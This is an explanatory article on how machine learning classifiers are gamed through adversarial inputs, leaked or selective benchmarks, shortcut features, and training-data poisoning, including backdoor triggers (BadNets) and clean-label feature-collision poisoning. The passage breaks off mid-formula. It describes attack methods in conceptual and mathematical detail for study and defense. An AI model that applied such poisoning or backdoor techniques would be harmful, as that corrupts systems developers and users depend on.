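# How machine learning systems are gamed through their data, their benchmarks and their inputs

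## Where a learned classifier can be gamed

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. A classifier uses such a rule to assign an input to one of several classes, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or "tumour" or "no tumour" for a scan. Developers score a classifier on examples they have set aside for testing. Researchers and buyers compare products by those scores, while email providers, banks and hospitals act on the outputs, so people can gain from tampering with either. Gaming a classifier means making it misbehave, or making it look better than it is, by changing the data it learns from, the data or marking scheme used to score it, or the input it receives in use.

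Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have the same openings, but they are easier to see in something small.

### A spam filter with five words

The filter below has a weight for each of five words. To score a message, it adds up the weights of the words that occur in it and then adds a constant of −1. A positive score means spam.

| Word | Weight | What the weight reflects |
|---|---|---|
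| free | +2 | about 7 times as common in spam |
| prize | +2.5 | about 12 times as common in spam |
| meeting | −1.5 | about 4.5 times as common in legitimate mail |
| agenda | −1.5 | about 4.5 times as common in legitimate mail |
| thanks | −1 | about 2.7 times as common in legitimate mail |

"Free prize" scores 2 + 2.5 − 1 = 3.5 and goes to the spam folder. "Meeting agenda" scores −4 and reaches the inbox. A message containing none of the five words scores −1 and also reaches the inbox.

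A rule of this form, a weighted sum compared with a threshold, is a linear classifier. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, noted that many spam filters were of this kind. The weights come from counting. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, set out the arithmetic for naive Bayes, a standard method that treats the words of a message as independent of one another once the class is known. The weight of a word is then the logarithm of a ratio:

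weight = ln (share of spam containing the word ÷ share of legitimate mail containing it)

If "prize" occurs in 12.2% of the spam and 1% of the legitimate mail, its weight is ln 12.2, or 2.5. A full naive Bayes filter also uses evidence from missing words, which the small one ignores. The constant accounts for how common spam is overall and how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. With equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, a constant of −1 means that the filter flags a message only when its words make spam at least 2.7 times as likely as the alternative, which is a sensible margin for anyone who would rather see some spam than lose legitimate mail.

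### Training, validation and test

Suppose the developer starts with 10,000 emails that people have already sorted by hand, and splits them at random. The program counts words and computes weights from 7,000 of them, the training set. The developer uses another 1,500, the validation set, to choose between versions of the filter, such as versions with a constant of −1 or −2, or with five words or five hundred. The developer leaves the last 1,500, the test set, untouched until that choice is final, then uses them to estimate how well the filter will do on new mail.

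The training messages cannot provide that estimate. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its chapter "Generalization", compares two students preparing for an exam with past papers. One memorises every answer, while the other learns patterns and gets 90% right. The memoriser scores 100% if the exam reuses old questions but may do badly on new ones, where the other student still scores 90%. A classifier with enough adjustable weights can memorise its training messages in the same way, since it can fit any set of labels, even random ones.

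In symbols, let f be the classifier and let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The training error is the average loss over the n training examples:

training error = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The developer wants to know the filter's generalisation error, which the University of Edinburgh's course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* define as the expected loss on a random future example. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody has all future mail, but a test set can estimate it, much as an opinion poll estimates the views of a population. The filter is fixed before it is tested, so its error on the test messages is an ordinary sample average with an ordinary margin of error. At 95% accuracy on 1,500 messages, the margin is about one percentage point either way. The training error has no such guarantee, because the program chose the filter's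 weights to fit the training messages.

Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, advises using the test set once, on a single model, at the end of the project. In practice, good test data are expensive, and few people discard them after one use. *Dive into Deep Learning* acknowledges that the accuracies it reports for its own experiments are validation accuracies, because it has no true test set.

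### What the score takes for granted

A test score predicts later performance only if the test data and later data come from the same source and the model was not fitted to the test.

Statisticians call the same-source assumption IID, for "independent and identically distributed", meaning that every example is a separate draw from one unchanging pool. Learning is hopeless without some link between the training data and the test data. A University of British Columbia lecture illustrates this with an adversary who creates the test set by flipping every label in the training data, so that a rule learned from one set is wrong on the other. The assumption also fails in ordinary use, though less drastically. If the five-word filter is moved from an office to a school in prize-giving season, "Thanks for the prize" scores 0.5 and goes to the spam folder. The filter's test score from the office was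 accurate only for office mail.

The second condition fails whenever the test influences the model. In an example from the University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting*, a researcher with 1,000 items keeps 100 for testing and finds that an existing method gets 68% right and her own 64%. The gap is four items, and chance can move a score on 100 items by about that much. She then thinks of a setting she could alter. If she keeps altering settings and retesting, one version will probably come out ahead whether or not it is any better.

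Both conditions can fail by accident. Deliberately breaking the first one, on a large scale and for money, began with spam. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, says that spam detectors were among the first security uses of machine learning and, for that reason, the first to be attacked. Dalvi and colleagues described how naive Bayes filters did well until spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up telltale ones with stray punctuation. Developers adapted the filters, and the spammers found new tricks. Methods already existed for data that drift over time, but Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that these methods do not allow the drift to depend on the classifier itself. Spam drifts in this way because spammers change their mail in response to the filter.

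They treated filtering as a game in which the filter's owner loses with each misclassified message and the spammer gains with each message that gets through. The spammer loses some of the benefit with every change, since a message disguised beyond recognition no longer sells anything. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues divided attacks on learning systems in general into those made during training and those made afterwards. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field to the spam papers of 2004 and object to the habit of dating it from 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention to image classifiers that fail on imperceptibly altered pictures. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists an even earlier study by Kearns and Li from 1988, and dates the first poisoned spam filter to 2008.

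### Six places to interfere

The five-word filter's weights come from counts in its training mail, so anyone who can add to that mail can change the weights. A message whose only listed word is "prize" scores 1.5. If enough messages containing "prize" enter the training set marked as legitimate, the word's weight drops below 1 and the same message passes. Many filters keep learning from what users report as spam or move out of the spam folder, so strangers can slightly influence the training data.

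The same filter can get a different test score if the test messages change. "Cheap pills" contains none of the five words, so it scores −1 and reaches the inbox. On 100 spam messages that all offer free prizes, the filter catches every one. If half of those messages are replaced with pill advertisements like this one, it catches 50. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one can't tell how much it depends on which messages were chosen.

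Teams can also learn about hidden test data from their scores. In a contest with a public leaderboard, a team submits a model, sees its score and adjusts the model. A Google blog post on such contests explains that the first adjustment made in response to a score already makes the model depend on the test data. After that, the public score may keep rising while true performance stays the same, even if no one ever sees the test answers. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, compares the danger to testing one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne until one passes the usual threshold for significance.

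Test answers may also leak into the training data. Suppose a filter is right on 80% of fresh messages, but 30% of the test messages, with their labels, were in its training set. If it has memorised those, it scores 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80 = 86% on the test. Lones describes a subtler leak, in which a developer selects features (here, the words to count) by looking at all the data before splitting off the test set, so the test messages influence which words the filter uses.

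The grader, meaning whatever turns outputs into a score, can also be gamed. This is true even for spam, where the grader is just a list of correct labels and a few lines of code. If the test contains 900 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages, a filter that never flags anything is 90% accurate. Essays and conversations have no list of correct labels, so the grader is a person or another model, with preferences that someone can study.

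Finally, the filter can be gamed through its input once it is in service. A spammer who adds "meeting", "agenda" and "thanks" to "free prize" lowers the message's score from 3.5 to −0.5, and the message gets through. No two of these added words would be enough. The filter and its test score stay the same.

### Who interferes, and with what

The spammer is the standard example of an outsider, someone who attacks a system that belongs to somebody else. Biggio and Roli describe such attackers by their goal, knowledge and capability. A spammer may want certain messages to get through while the filter otherwise works normally, or may want the filter to fail so badly that its owner switches it off. He controls his own messages and perhaps some of the training data. He usually can't reach the test set or the grader, and he has little use for them because a high test score doesn't benefit him.

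Model builders control the model, the training set and the number of versions they try, but they are supposed to have no influence on the test. They are under considerable pressure to score high. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the justification for a new machine learning method largely depends on beating the best existing result on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Hardt observes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that technology executives now recite to shareholders their scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. He also notes that researchers put test sets on the internet, although according to statistical theory they should have locked them in a vault.

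Hardt still sees some use in benchmark results. A model's accuracy on one dataset often doesn't carry over to another, even a similar one, but the ranking of models mostly did for the image classifiers of the 2010s. A builder's inflated accuracy figure may therefore mislead a customer who needs to know how many messages the filter will lose, but the better filter may still rank first, at least if every competitor has inflated its figure by a similar amount.

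The evaluator, often a researcher writing a paper, wants to reach a particular conclusion, perhaps that the new method beats the old one or that filters of this type do not work at all. A low score can therefore be as useful as a high one. The evaluator chooses the test data, the measure, the rival systems and which runs to publish. The UBC lecture also has a rule against changing the test set to get the result you want.

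One person can hold two of these positions. In research, the academic who invents a filter normally also publishes the comparison with its rivals, and so is both builder and evaluator. A beginner can also inflate a score by accident, and the result looks exactly like a score inflated on purpose. Lones wrote his list of leaks as a guide to common mistakes like this. Security research mostly leaves these accidental cases aside. NIST's classification of attacks, for example, excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary. As a result, the literature on attackers and the literature on benchmarks overlap less than their subjects do.

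### White-box and black-box access

An outsider's options depend heavily on how much of the model he can see. In a white-box attack he has access to its internal parameters, here the five weights and the constant. Without sending a message, he can calculate that "free prize" has to lose at least 3.5 points and which words will do it. NIST defines the term more strictly, requiring full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Researchers study this case because it is the worst one. Biggio and Roli treat the damage a white-box attacker can do as an upper bound on what a less informed attacker could achieve.

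In a black-box attack, the parameters are hidden and the attacker learns only from what the system does. Lowd and Meek thought the 2004 work was unrealistic in assuming perfect knowledge, so they hid the weights from their attacker. He knew which features the filter used, started with one message that it flagged and one that it passed, and could submit others to see the verdict. Suppose "free" scores 1 and goes to the spam folder, while "free meeting" scores −0.5 and arrives. The messages differ only in the word "meeting", so that word must have a negative weight. A spammer can find this out in a minute by sending both messages to a mailbox of his own.

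Many writers put a gray-box category between white-box and black-box, for an attacker who knows the type of model but not its weights, or who trains a copy on similar data and practises on the copy. These cases count as black-box if the categories are defined by access to the parameters. Biggio and Roli add that every attacker knows something about the target. Anyone attacking a spam filter knows that it sorts email, has a fair idea of the mail it was trained on, and can guess that the words in a message affect how it is classified.

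A builder, by contrast, can read every weight in his own model but cannot see the test set. He can query it only by submitting a model and looking at the score.

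## How a classifier comes to rely on the wrong feature

A builder can read the weights of a five-word filter and see which words matter, but an image classifier may have millions of weights, which reveal very little about what it responds to. Sometimes the classifier relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere. Researchers also call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was watching his questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see them.

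A classifier can come to rely on the wrong feature without any attacker. Training changes its weights to reduce errors on the training examples, so the classifier can learn to use any feature that helps, whether that is a shadow on a lung or a letter in the corner of the X-ray.

### Two hospitals and a marker

Suppose a developer pools 1,000 chest scans from each of two hospitals. Hospital A treats mostly serious cases, and its scanner prints a small marker on every image. Hospital B sees mostly healthy people, and its scanner prints no marker.

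| | Ill | Well |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (marker) | 900 | 100 |
| Hospital B (no marker) | 100 | 900 |

The rule "marker means ill" correctly classifies 1,800 of the 2,000 patients, or 90%. A random split puts roughly the same proportions into the training and validation sets, so the rule scores about 90% on both. At a third hospital, with no marker and half its patients ill, the rule labels every patient healthy and scores 50%. It was also medically useless at the first two hospitals, because it gave every patient within each hospital the same answer.

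The marker appears on the scans of 90% of the ill and 10% of the well, so the naive Bayes arithmetic of the spam filter gives it a weight of ln 9, or 2.2. A real sign of disease that shows in 60% of the ill and 20% of the well would get ln 3, or 1.1, half the marker's weight. If the developer also had a classifier that read the lungs and was right 80% of the time at any hospital, it would score below the marker's 90% in validation, and on those scores he would discard it. More scans from the same two hospitals wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimate of that 90% more precise.

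Ribeiro and colleagues found the same reversal with newsgroup posts (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). Their classifier separated posts on Christianity from posts on atheism with 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts, partly by using message headers and authors' names. On 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects, it scored 57.3%, where guessing would get 50%. A second version, trained after people had removed many of these features by hand, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages, so choosing by test score would have favored the version that did worse on the web pages.

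### Wolves, horses and tanks

The same paper describes a well-known classifier that confuses huskies with wolves. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it badly, on 20 pictures chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without it. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw which parts of each picture had driven the decision, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment suggests that trained people can overlook a shortcut, but it doesn't show how often shortcuts arise by accident.

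A misleading feature arose by accident in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a deep neural network with an older type of classifier. The two did almost equally well on horses, with an average precision (a score for ranking the horse pictures above the rest) of 81.60 for the network and 80.45 for the older classifier. But about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag near the bottom left corner, and the older classifier was relying on it. It stopped labelling a horse picture as a horse when the researchers erased the tag, and labelled a sports car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto the picture. It also recognised boats largely by the water beneath them, and labelled a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

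People often make the same point with a much older story, for which nobody has confirmed a source. In the story, researchers train a network to spot tanks hidden among trees, and it does well until they take new photographs, when it fails completely. Someone then notices that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay that traces the story, concludes that it probably never happened. *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post, identifies an early paper that already called it a legend and gave no reference.

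### Chest X-rays

The two-hospital example simplifies a result from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), a study of 158,323 radiographs. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers scored their networks by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random well one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861 on the combined test set from the two hospitals.

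A version of the network trained to tell the hospitals apart was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right, but it didn't need them, since most regions of a typical image were enough to identify the hospital.

A more extreme case arose in 2020, when several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs. The groups had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources perfectly separated positives from negatives. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system from 408 positive images, gathered from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. It did well on held-out images from the same sources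 but lost half its predictive performance on images from Spain. Using simpler models or labelling the Spanish images more strictly did not improve the results. A network trained on the Spanish data, where both kinds of image came from the same region, also did poorly on images from elsewhere.

Careful data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each test for one kind of shortcut. They could separate positive from negative images by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

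Newer models still have this problem. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists known medical shortcuts, among them surgeons' pen marks on skin, the make of an MRI scanner, and signals that human experts cannot see. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites tests on four large X-ray collections in which no network design held up consistently when the data changed, and the data mattered more than the design. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reviews work on foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. It reports an experiment on tissue slides digitised by different scanners. Training a model to represent the same specimen alike on every scanner cut the variability of its predictions across scanners from 0.389 to 0.121 and raised its AUC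 for a cancer gene, EGFR, from 0.738 to 0.768. The original model's predictions therefore depended partly on the scanner, though this doesn't prove that the model was using the scanner as a clue to the diagnosis.

### Answering half the question

In language tasks, a classifier can learn a shortcut from the habits of the people who write the examples. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true, makes it false or leaves it open. For a large dataset called SNLI, paid workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, so it had no premise to make an inference from. It scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer.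 On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts, it scored about 53%.

The workers had been saving time with shortcuts. They often wrote a false sentence by adding "not" or "nobody". They wrote one that might be true by adding a purpose, such as saying that a woman selling bamboo sticks was doing it "to help provide for her family", and a true one by replacing "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, because the worked example for SNLI used two of these three methods.

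To see how much full models depended on such cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test questions into those that the classifier that saw only the hypothesis got right and those it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The cues therefore inflated its overall score of 86.5%, but 72.7% is still far above guessing, so the model was doing more than spotting telltale words. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak and colleagues tested classifiers that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets. On six of them, the classifiers clearly did better than always choosing the most common answer.

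Replacing the workers with language models did not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could also label model-written hypotheses without the premise. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' sentences share cues that differ from SNLI's. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a training method that gives less weight to examples with strong cues. Removing the method lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 percentage points, but that test was unlikely to show a large benefit, because its questions contain the same cues and a model can still use them to answer correctly.

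The evidence is less direct for the large models behind current chatbots. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript. In five obscure languages, with the documentation supplied, no model solved more than about 11%. A model that had learned to program in general should have done better, but these languages are awkward by design, and failing at something unfamiliar is different from using a shortcut. Sharma and Chopra also cite a 2024 finding that reordering the options in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, can lower a model's accuracy by up to 13%. This is more direct evidence of a shortcut, since the order of the options has nothing to do with the right answer.

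### How a curator could use a shortcut

A curator, meaning whoever decides which examples go into a dataset, could create a shortcut deliberately. In the two-hospital example, let a share p of the patients from hospital A be ill, and a share 1 − p of those from hospital B. The accuracy of "marker means ill" is then:

accuracy = ½ × p + ½ × p = p

The curator can therefore choose the score. To get 95%, he selects patients so that 95% of those from A and 5% of those from B are ill. Every image is real and every label is correct. The developer can split the data at random and leave the test set untouched until the end, and the classifier will still score 95% without using any information about the lungs.

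Zech and colleagues ran something close to this as a controlled experiment. From the Mount Sinai and NIH images they drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and 5% ill overall, and changed only how the illness was divided between the two. Three of the five groups give the pattern:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
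| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Changing only the choice of patients raised the internal score from mediocre to impressive, while the score in Indiana stayed the same or fell. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the two columns in the lower rows is too large to be due to chance.

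A reader can catch this trick by asking for the AUC at each hospital separately. The marker rule gives every patient at a hospital the same score, so its AUC there is 0.5. Accuracy would not reveal the trick, because calling everyone at hospital A ill is 90% accurate. The pneumonia network's AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test, but 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The check requires knowing where each image came from, which a dishonest curator can leave out. DeGrave and colleagues want researchers to report such details routinely.

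### Looking for the shortcut

The most obvious remedy is to test on data from another source, which is how both X-ray studies found the problem. Accuracy doesn't always drop in such a test. When Zech and colleagues trained networks on one hospital at a time, the networks did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital they were trained on. A good score on outside data also doesn't prove that a model detects the disease, since the same shortcut may work at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a network can recognise a patient's sex in radiographs from almost anywhere, so if the disease is more common in men at both hospitals, the network can use sex as a shortcut at both. Chest drains are a worse shortcut. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so they often appear in images labelled as showing one. A network that relies on drains could pass a test at any hospital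 that uses them, then miss emergency patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain yet, and who need the diagnosis.

A more direct method is to edit the suspected feature and see whether the answer changes, as with the horse tag. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative radiograph. The network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a millionfold, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. That comparison is needed because any edit can affect a network's output. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that even a model trained on images without a shortcut did much worse when the researchers added noise to the test images. Researchers also can't test a feature they haven't noticed, and a hospital's signature that is spread over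 the whole image is hard to remove.

Attribution maps, which are heatmaps showing how much each part of an image contributed to the output, can help people find features that a classifier may be wrongly relying on. They led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the horse tag. But people can miss things when they inspect the maps. The deep network in the same study recognised some aeroplanes by the strips of padding that software had added at the edges of the picture. The researchers didn't notice this when they inspected the network's maps by eye, and found it only when a program sorted the maps into groups. A map also doesn't show which property of the highlighted area affected the output. If it highlights the lungs, the network may be responding to disease there or to the contrast of the film.

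Removing a known shortcut from the data can cause new problems. Gururangan and colleagues considered deleting the easy examples from SNLI but warned that this could create new cues. Without the false sentences that contain "no", the word would occur mostly in the other two classes and so indicate that a sentence is not false. They preferred to balance such words across the classes. Balancing worked for pneumonia, where equal rates at the two hospitals closed the gap with Indiana, although the internal score was much lower. Removing a shortcut is harder when the suspect feature also has medical meaning. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that forcing a model to ignore such a feature may remove a shortcut, a real difference between patients, or both.

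## Poisoning the training data of a classifier

The hospital marker got into the X-ray data by accident, and the classifier came to rely on it. An attacker who can add or change training examples can produce the same effect on purpose, which is called poisoning. The attacker may want to make the classifier less accurate overall, cause an error on one chosen input, or plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a sticker on a road sign.

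Any test will reveal poisoning that lowers a classifier's overall accuracy, but tests usually miss poisoning that targets a single input or plants a backdoor, because the test set is unlikely to contain that input or the backdoor's trigger.

Poisoning also lets an attacker influence how a classifier labels inputs that he can't change. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a filter to treat a competitor's emails as spam. The retailer can't reword those emails, as a spammer could reword his own, but he can send mail that the filter will learn from.

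### Twenty messages about prizes

Suppose a filter learns from 100 spam and 100 normal messages, and "prize" occurs in 40 of the spam messages and 1 of the normal ones. Naive Bayes gives the word a weight of ln(0.40 ÷ 0.01) = ln 40, or about 3.7. If the constant is −1, a message whose only listed word is "prize" scores 3.7 − 1 = 2.7 and goes to the spam folder.

An attacker now gets 20 messages containing "prize" into the training set with the label "normal", perhaps by sending people harmless prize-draw newsletters that they keep. The word then occurs in 21 of 120 normal messages, or 17.5%, and its weight falls to ln(0.40 ÷ 0.175) = 0.83. If the constant stays at −1, the same message scores −0.17 and reaches the inbox.

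The poison makes up 9% of the enlarged training set, and the earlier messages have more effect than the later ones. The first raises the word's share of normal mail from 1% to 2% and cuts the weight from 3.7 to 3.0, while the twentieth lowers the weight by only 0.04. Because the weight depends on a ratio, an attacker needs only a few messages to change the weight of a word that rarely appears in one class.

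### An optimisation inside an optimisation

Researchers write poisoning as a problem with two levels. Let D be the honest training data, P the poison, and θ the model's weights:

choose P to maximise A(θ_P), where θ_P is the θ that minimises Σ loss(f_θ(x), y) over all examples (x, y) in D and P

The first part is the attacker's choice, and the second is ordinary training by a developer who doesn't know that P is there. A measures how well the trained model achieves the attacker's goal. If the goal is general damage, A is the average loss on fresh examples. If the goal is an error on one input, A is the model's confidence in the wrong class for that input. If the goal is a backdoor, A is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label, minus a penalty for mistakes on clean inputs.

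The attacker can't evaluate a choice of P without training a model on it. Training the prize filter only requires counting, so he can do it on paper. For a network that takes days to train, he needs a way to predict the result.

### Flooding a real filter

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. They gave their attacker less freedom than the prize attacker has, since all his mail entered the training set as spam. He therefore couldn't make "prize" look innocent, but he could make innocent words look suspicious. SpamBayes starts from this score for each word:

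score = share of spam with the word ÷ (share of spam with it + share of normal mail with it)

It then adjusts the scores of rare words and combines the most telling ones into a verdict of spam, legitimate or unsure.

In their dictionary attack, each message contained tens of thousands of words. A word that occurs in 5 of 5,000 spam messages and 50 of 5,000 normal ones has a score of 0.09. After 101 attack messages, it occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.68. The same happens at once to every uncommon word in the attack messages. When attack messages made up 1% of a 10,000-message training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Those messages used a list of 90,000 words common in Usenet discussion groups. An English dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings.

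The figure of 1% understates the size of the attack. When poison messages made up 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages. A limit on message length would have stopped the attack, although Nelson and colleagues note that an attacker could adapt.

Their focused attack aims to block a particular email. A contractor, for example, could try to keep a client from seeing a rival's bid by sending spam that contains the names of the rival, its products and its staff. The researchers added 300 such messages to an inbox of 5,000 and let the attacker guess 30% of the words in the target email. The filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. With 100 messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified 32%. These percentages are rough, because there were only 20 targets.

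### One handwritten digit

Attacks on word counts are easy to plan because the words don't affect each other's scores. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes an attack on a harder target, the support vector machine. This classifier draws the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes, and only the examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect its position. A small change to one of those examples usually moves the boundary smoothly, so an attacker can calculate the effect in advance.

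In one experiment, researchers started with an image of a 7 labelled as a 1. They trained a classifier with it and calculated how changing each of its 784 pixels would affect the loss on 500 other digits. They then changed the pixels in the direction that raised the loss most, and repeated the process until the loss stopped rising. The 7 gradually straightened into something more like a 1. In the published runs, which covered this and two other pairs of digits, adding one such image to 100 training digits raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The mislabelled digits did much less harm before they were altered, so most of the damage came from the alterations.

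Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the whole training set, which they call generally unrealistic. Their training set was also tiny, at 100 digits, and the results varied a lot from one random sample to another.

### A sticker on a stop sign

Training a deep network takes a lot of computing power, so developers often pay a company to do it or download a network that somebody else has trained. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) looked at what a dishonest supplier could do. They trained a classifier of US road signs on data that included stop signs with a sticker on them, such as a yellow Post-it note, and labelled these signs as speed limits. The network learned to classify a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%, so a customer who tested it on such images would have had no reason to reject it.

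Gu and colleagues then retrained the network on Swedish signs, as a customer might. Its accuracy was 25% lower on average when the trigger was present. The backdoor survived retraining, but it now caused general errors instead of one particular mistake.

Unlike a supplier, an outsider can poison only a limited amount of the training data. Shafahi and colleagues cite a 2017 attack that planted a backdoor with about 50 training examples. By contrast, Gu and colleagues describe an earlier attack on a network that many users train together. The attacker poisoned 10% of the data and made the network misclassify one class 99% of the time, which an ordinary validation set would have revealed.

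### Poisons with the right label

A person who checks the labels would notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. Shafahi and colleagues therefore looked for poisons whose labels are correct. A deep network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer classifies the image from those. The attacker picks a target t, say a particular fish that he wants the network to call a dog, and a base b, an ordinary picture of a dog. He then computes a poison p:

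p = the image x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the features f(x) towards those of the fish. The second keeps the picture close to the dog, and β sets how close. The result looks like a dog to a person, who labels it "dog", but its features are nearly the same as the fish's, which researchers call a feature collision. When the last layer learns to classify the poisoned picture as a dog, the boundary shifts and the fish is classified as a dog too.

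Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on a ready-made network adapted to tell dogs from fish by retraining only its last layer. One poisoned image among 1,801 training images was enough to make the network misclassify the target. They repeated the experiment with 1,099 different targets, and the attack worked every time, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. They point out that the perfect score was partly due to the set-up, because the last layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training images and could therefore fit any label.

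The attack was much weaker when the researchers retrained every layer. A single poisoned frog no longer made the network misclassify an aeroplane, because the early layers changed and moved the frog's features back among those of the other frogs. To prevent this, they made 50 poisoned images from different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each. This succeeded about 60% of the time for birds and dogs, and the poisoned images made up no more than about 0.1% of the training set. The success rate was 70% against aeroplanes that were already hard for the network to classify, compared with 53% against random ones.

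The attacker doesn't need access to the training set, because he could leave his images on the web for a data collector to find. Researchers have since tried this against language models. The attacker does, however, need to know the network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) notes that feature collision is reliable when the attacker has the victim's network but less so when the victim's network computes features differently. Its attack therefore optimises the poison against several networks at once.

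Recent work suggests that a single success rate is a poor measure of a poisoning attack. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the success of backdoors and of attacks on single inputs varied widely with the training method, the network and the dataset. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to averaging over random targets, because some inputs are far easier to attack than others. They can use a model trained on clean data to predict which ones. They want researchers to judge attacks by the hardest targets, and defenders to find the easiest targets in advance and protect those first.

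### The same data in a different order

Networks learn from small batches of examples. After each batch, training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that batch, on the assumption that random batches are representative on average. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, removed the randomness and left the data alone. The weights after one pass through the data are approximately:

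θ₁ − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ Hⱼgₖ

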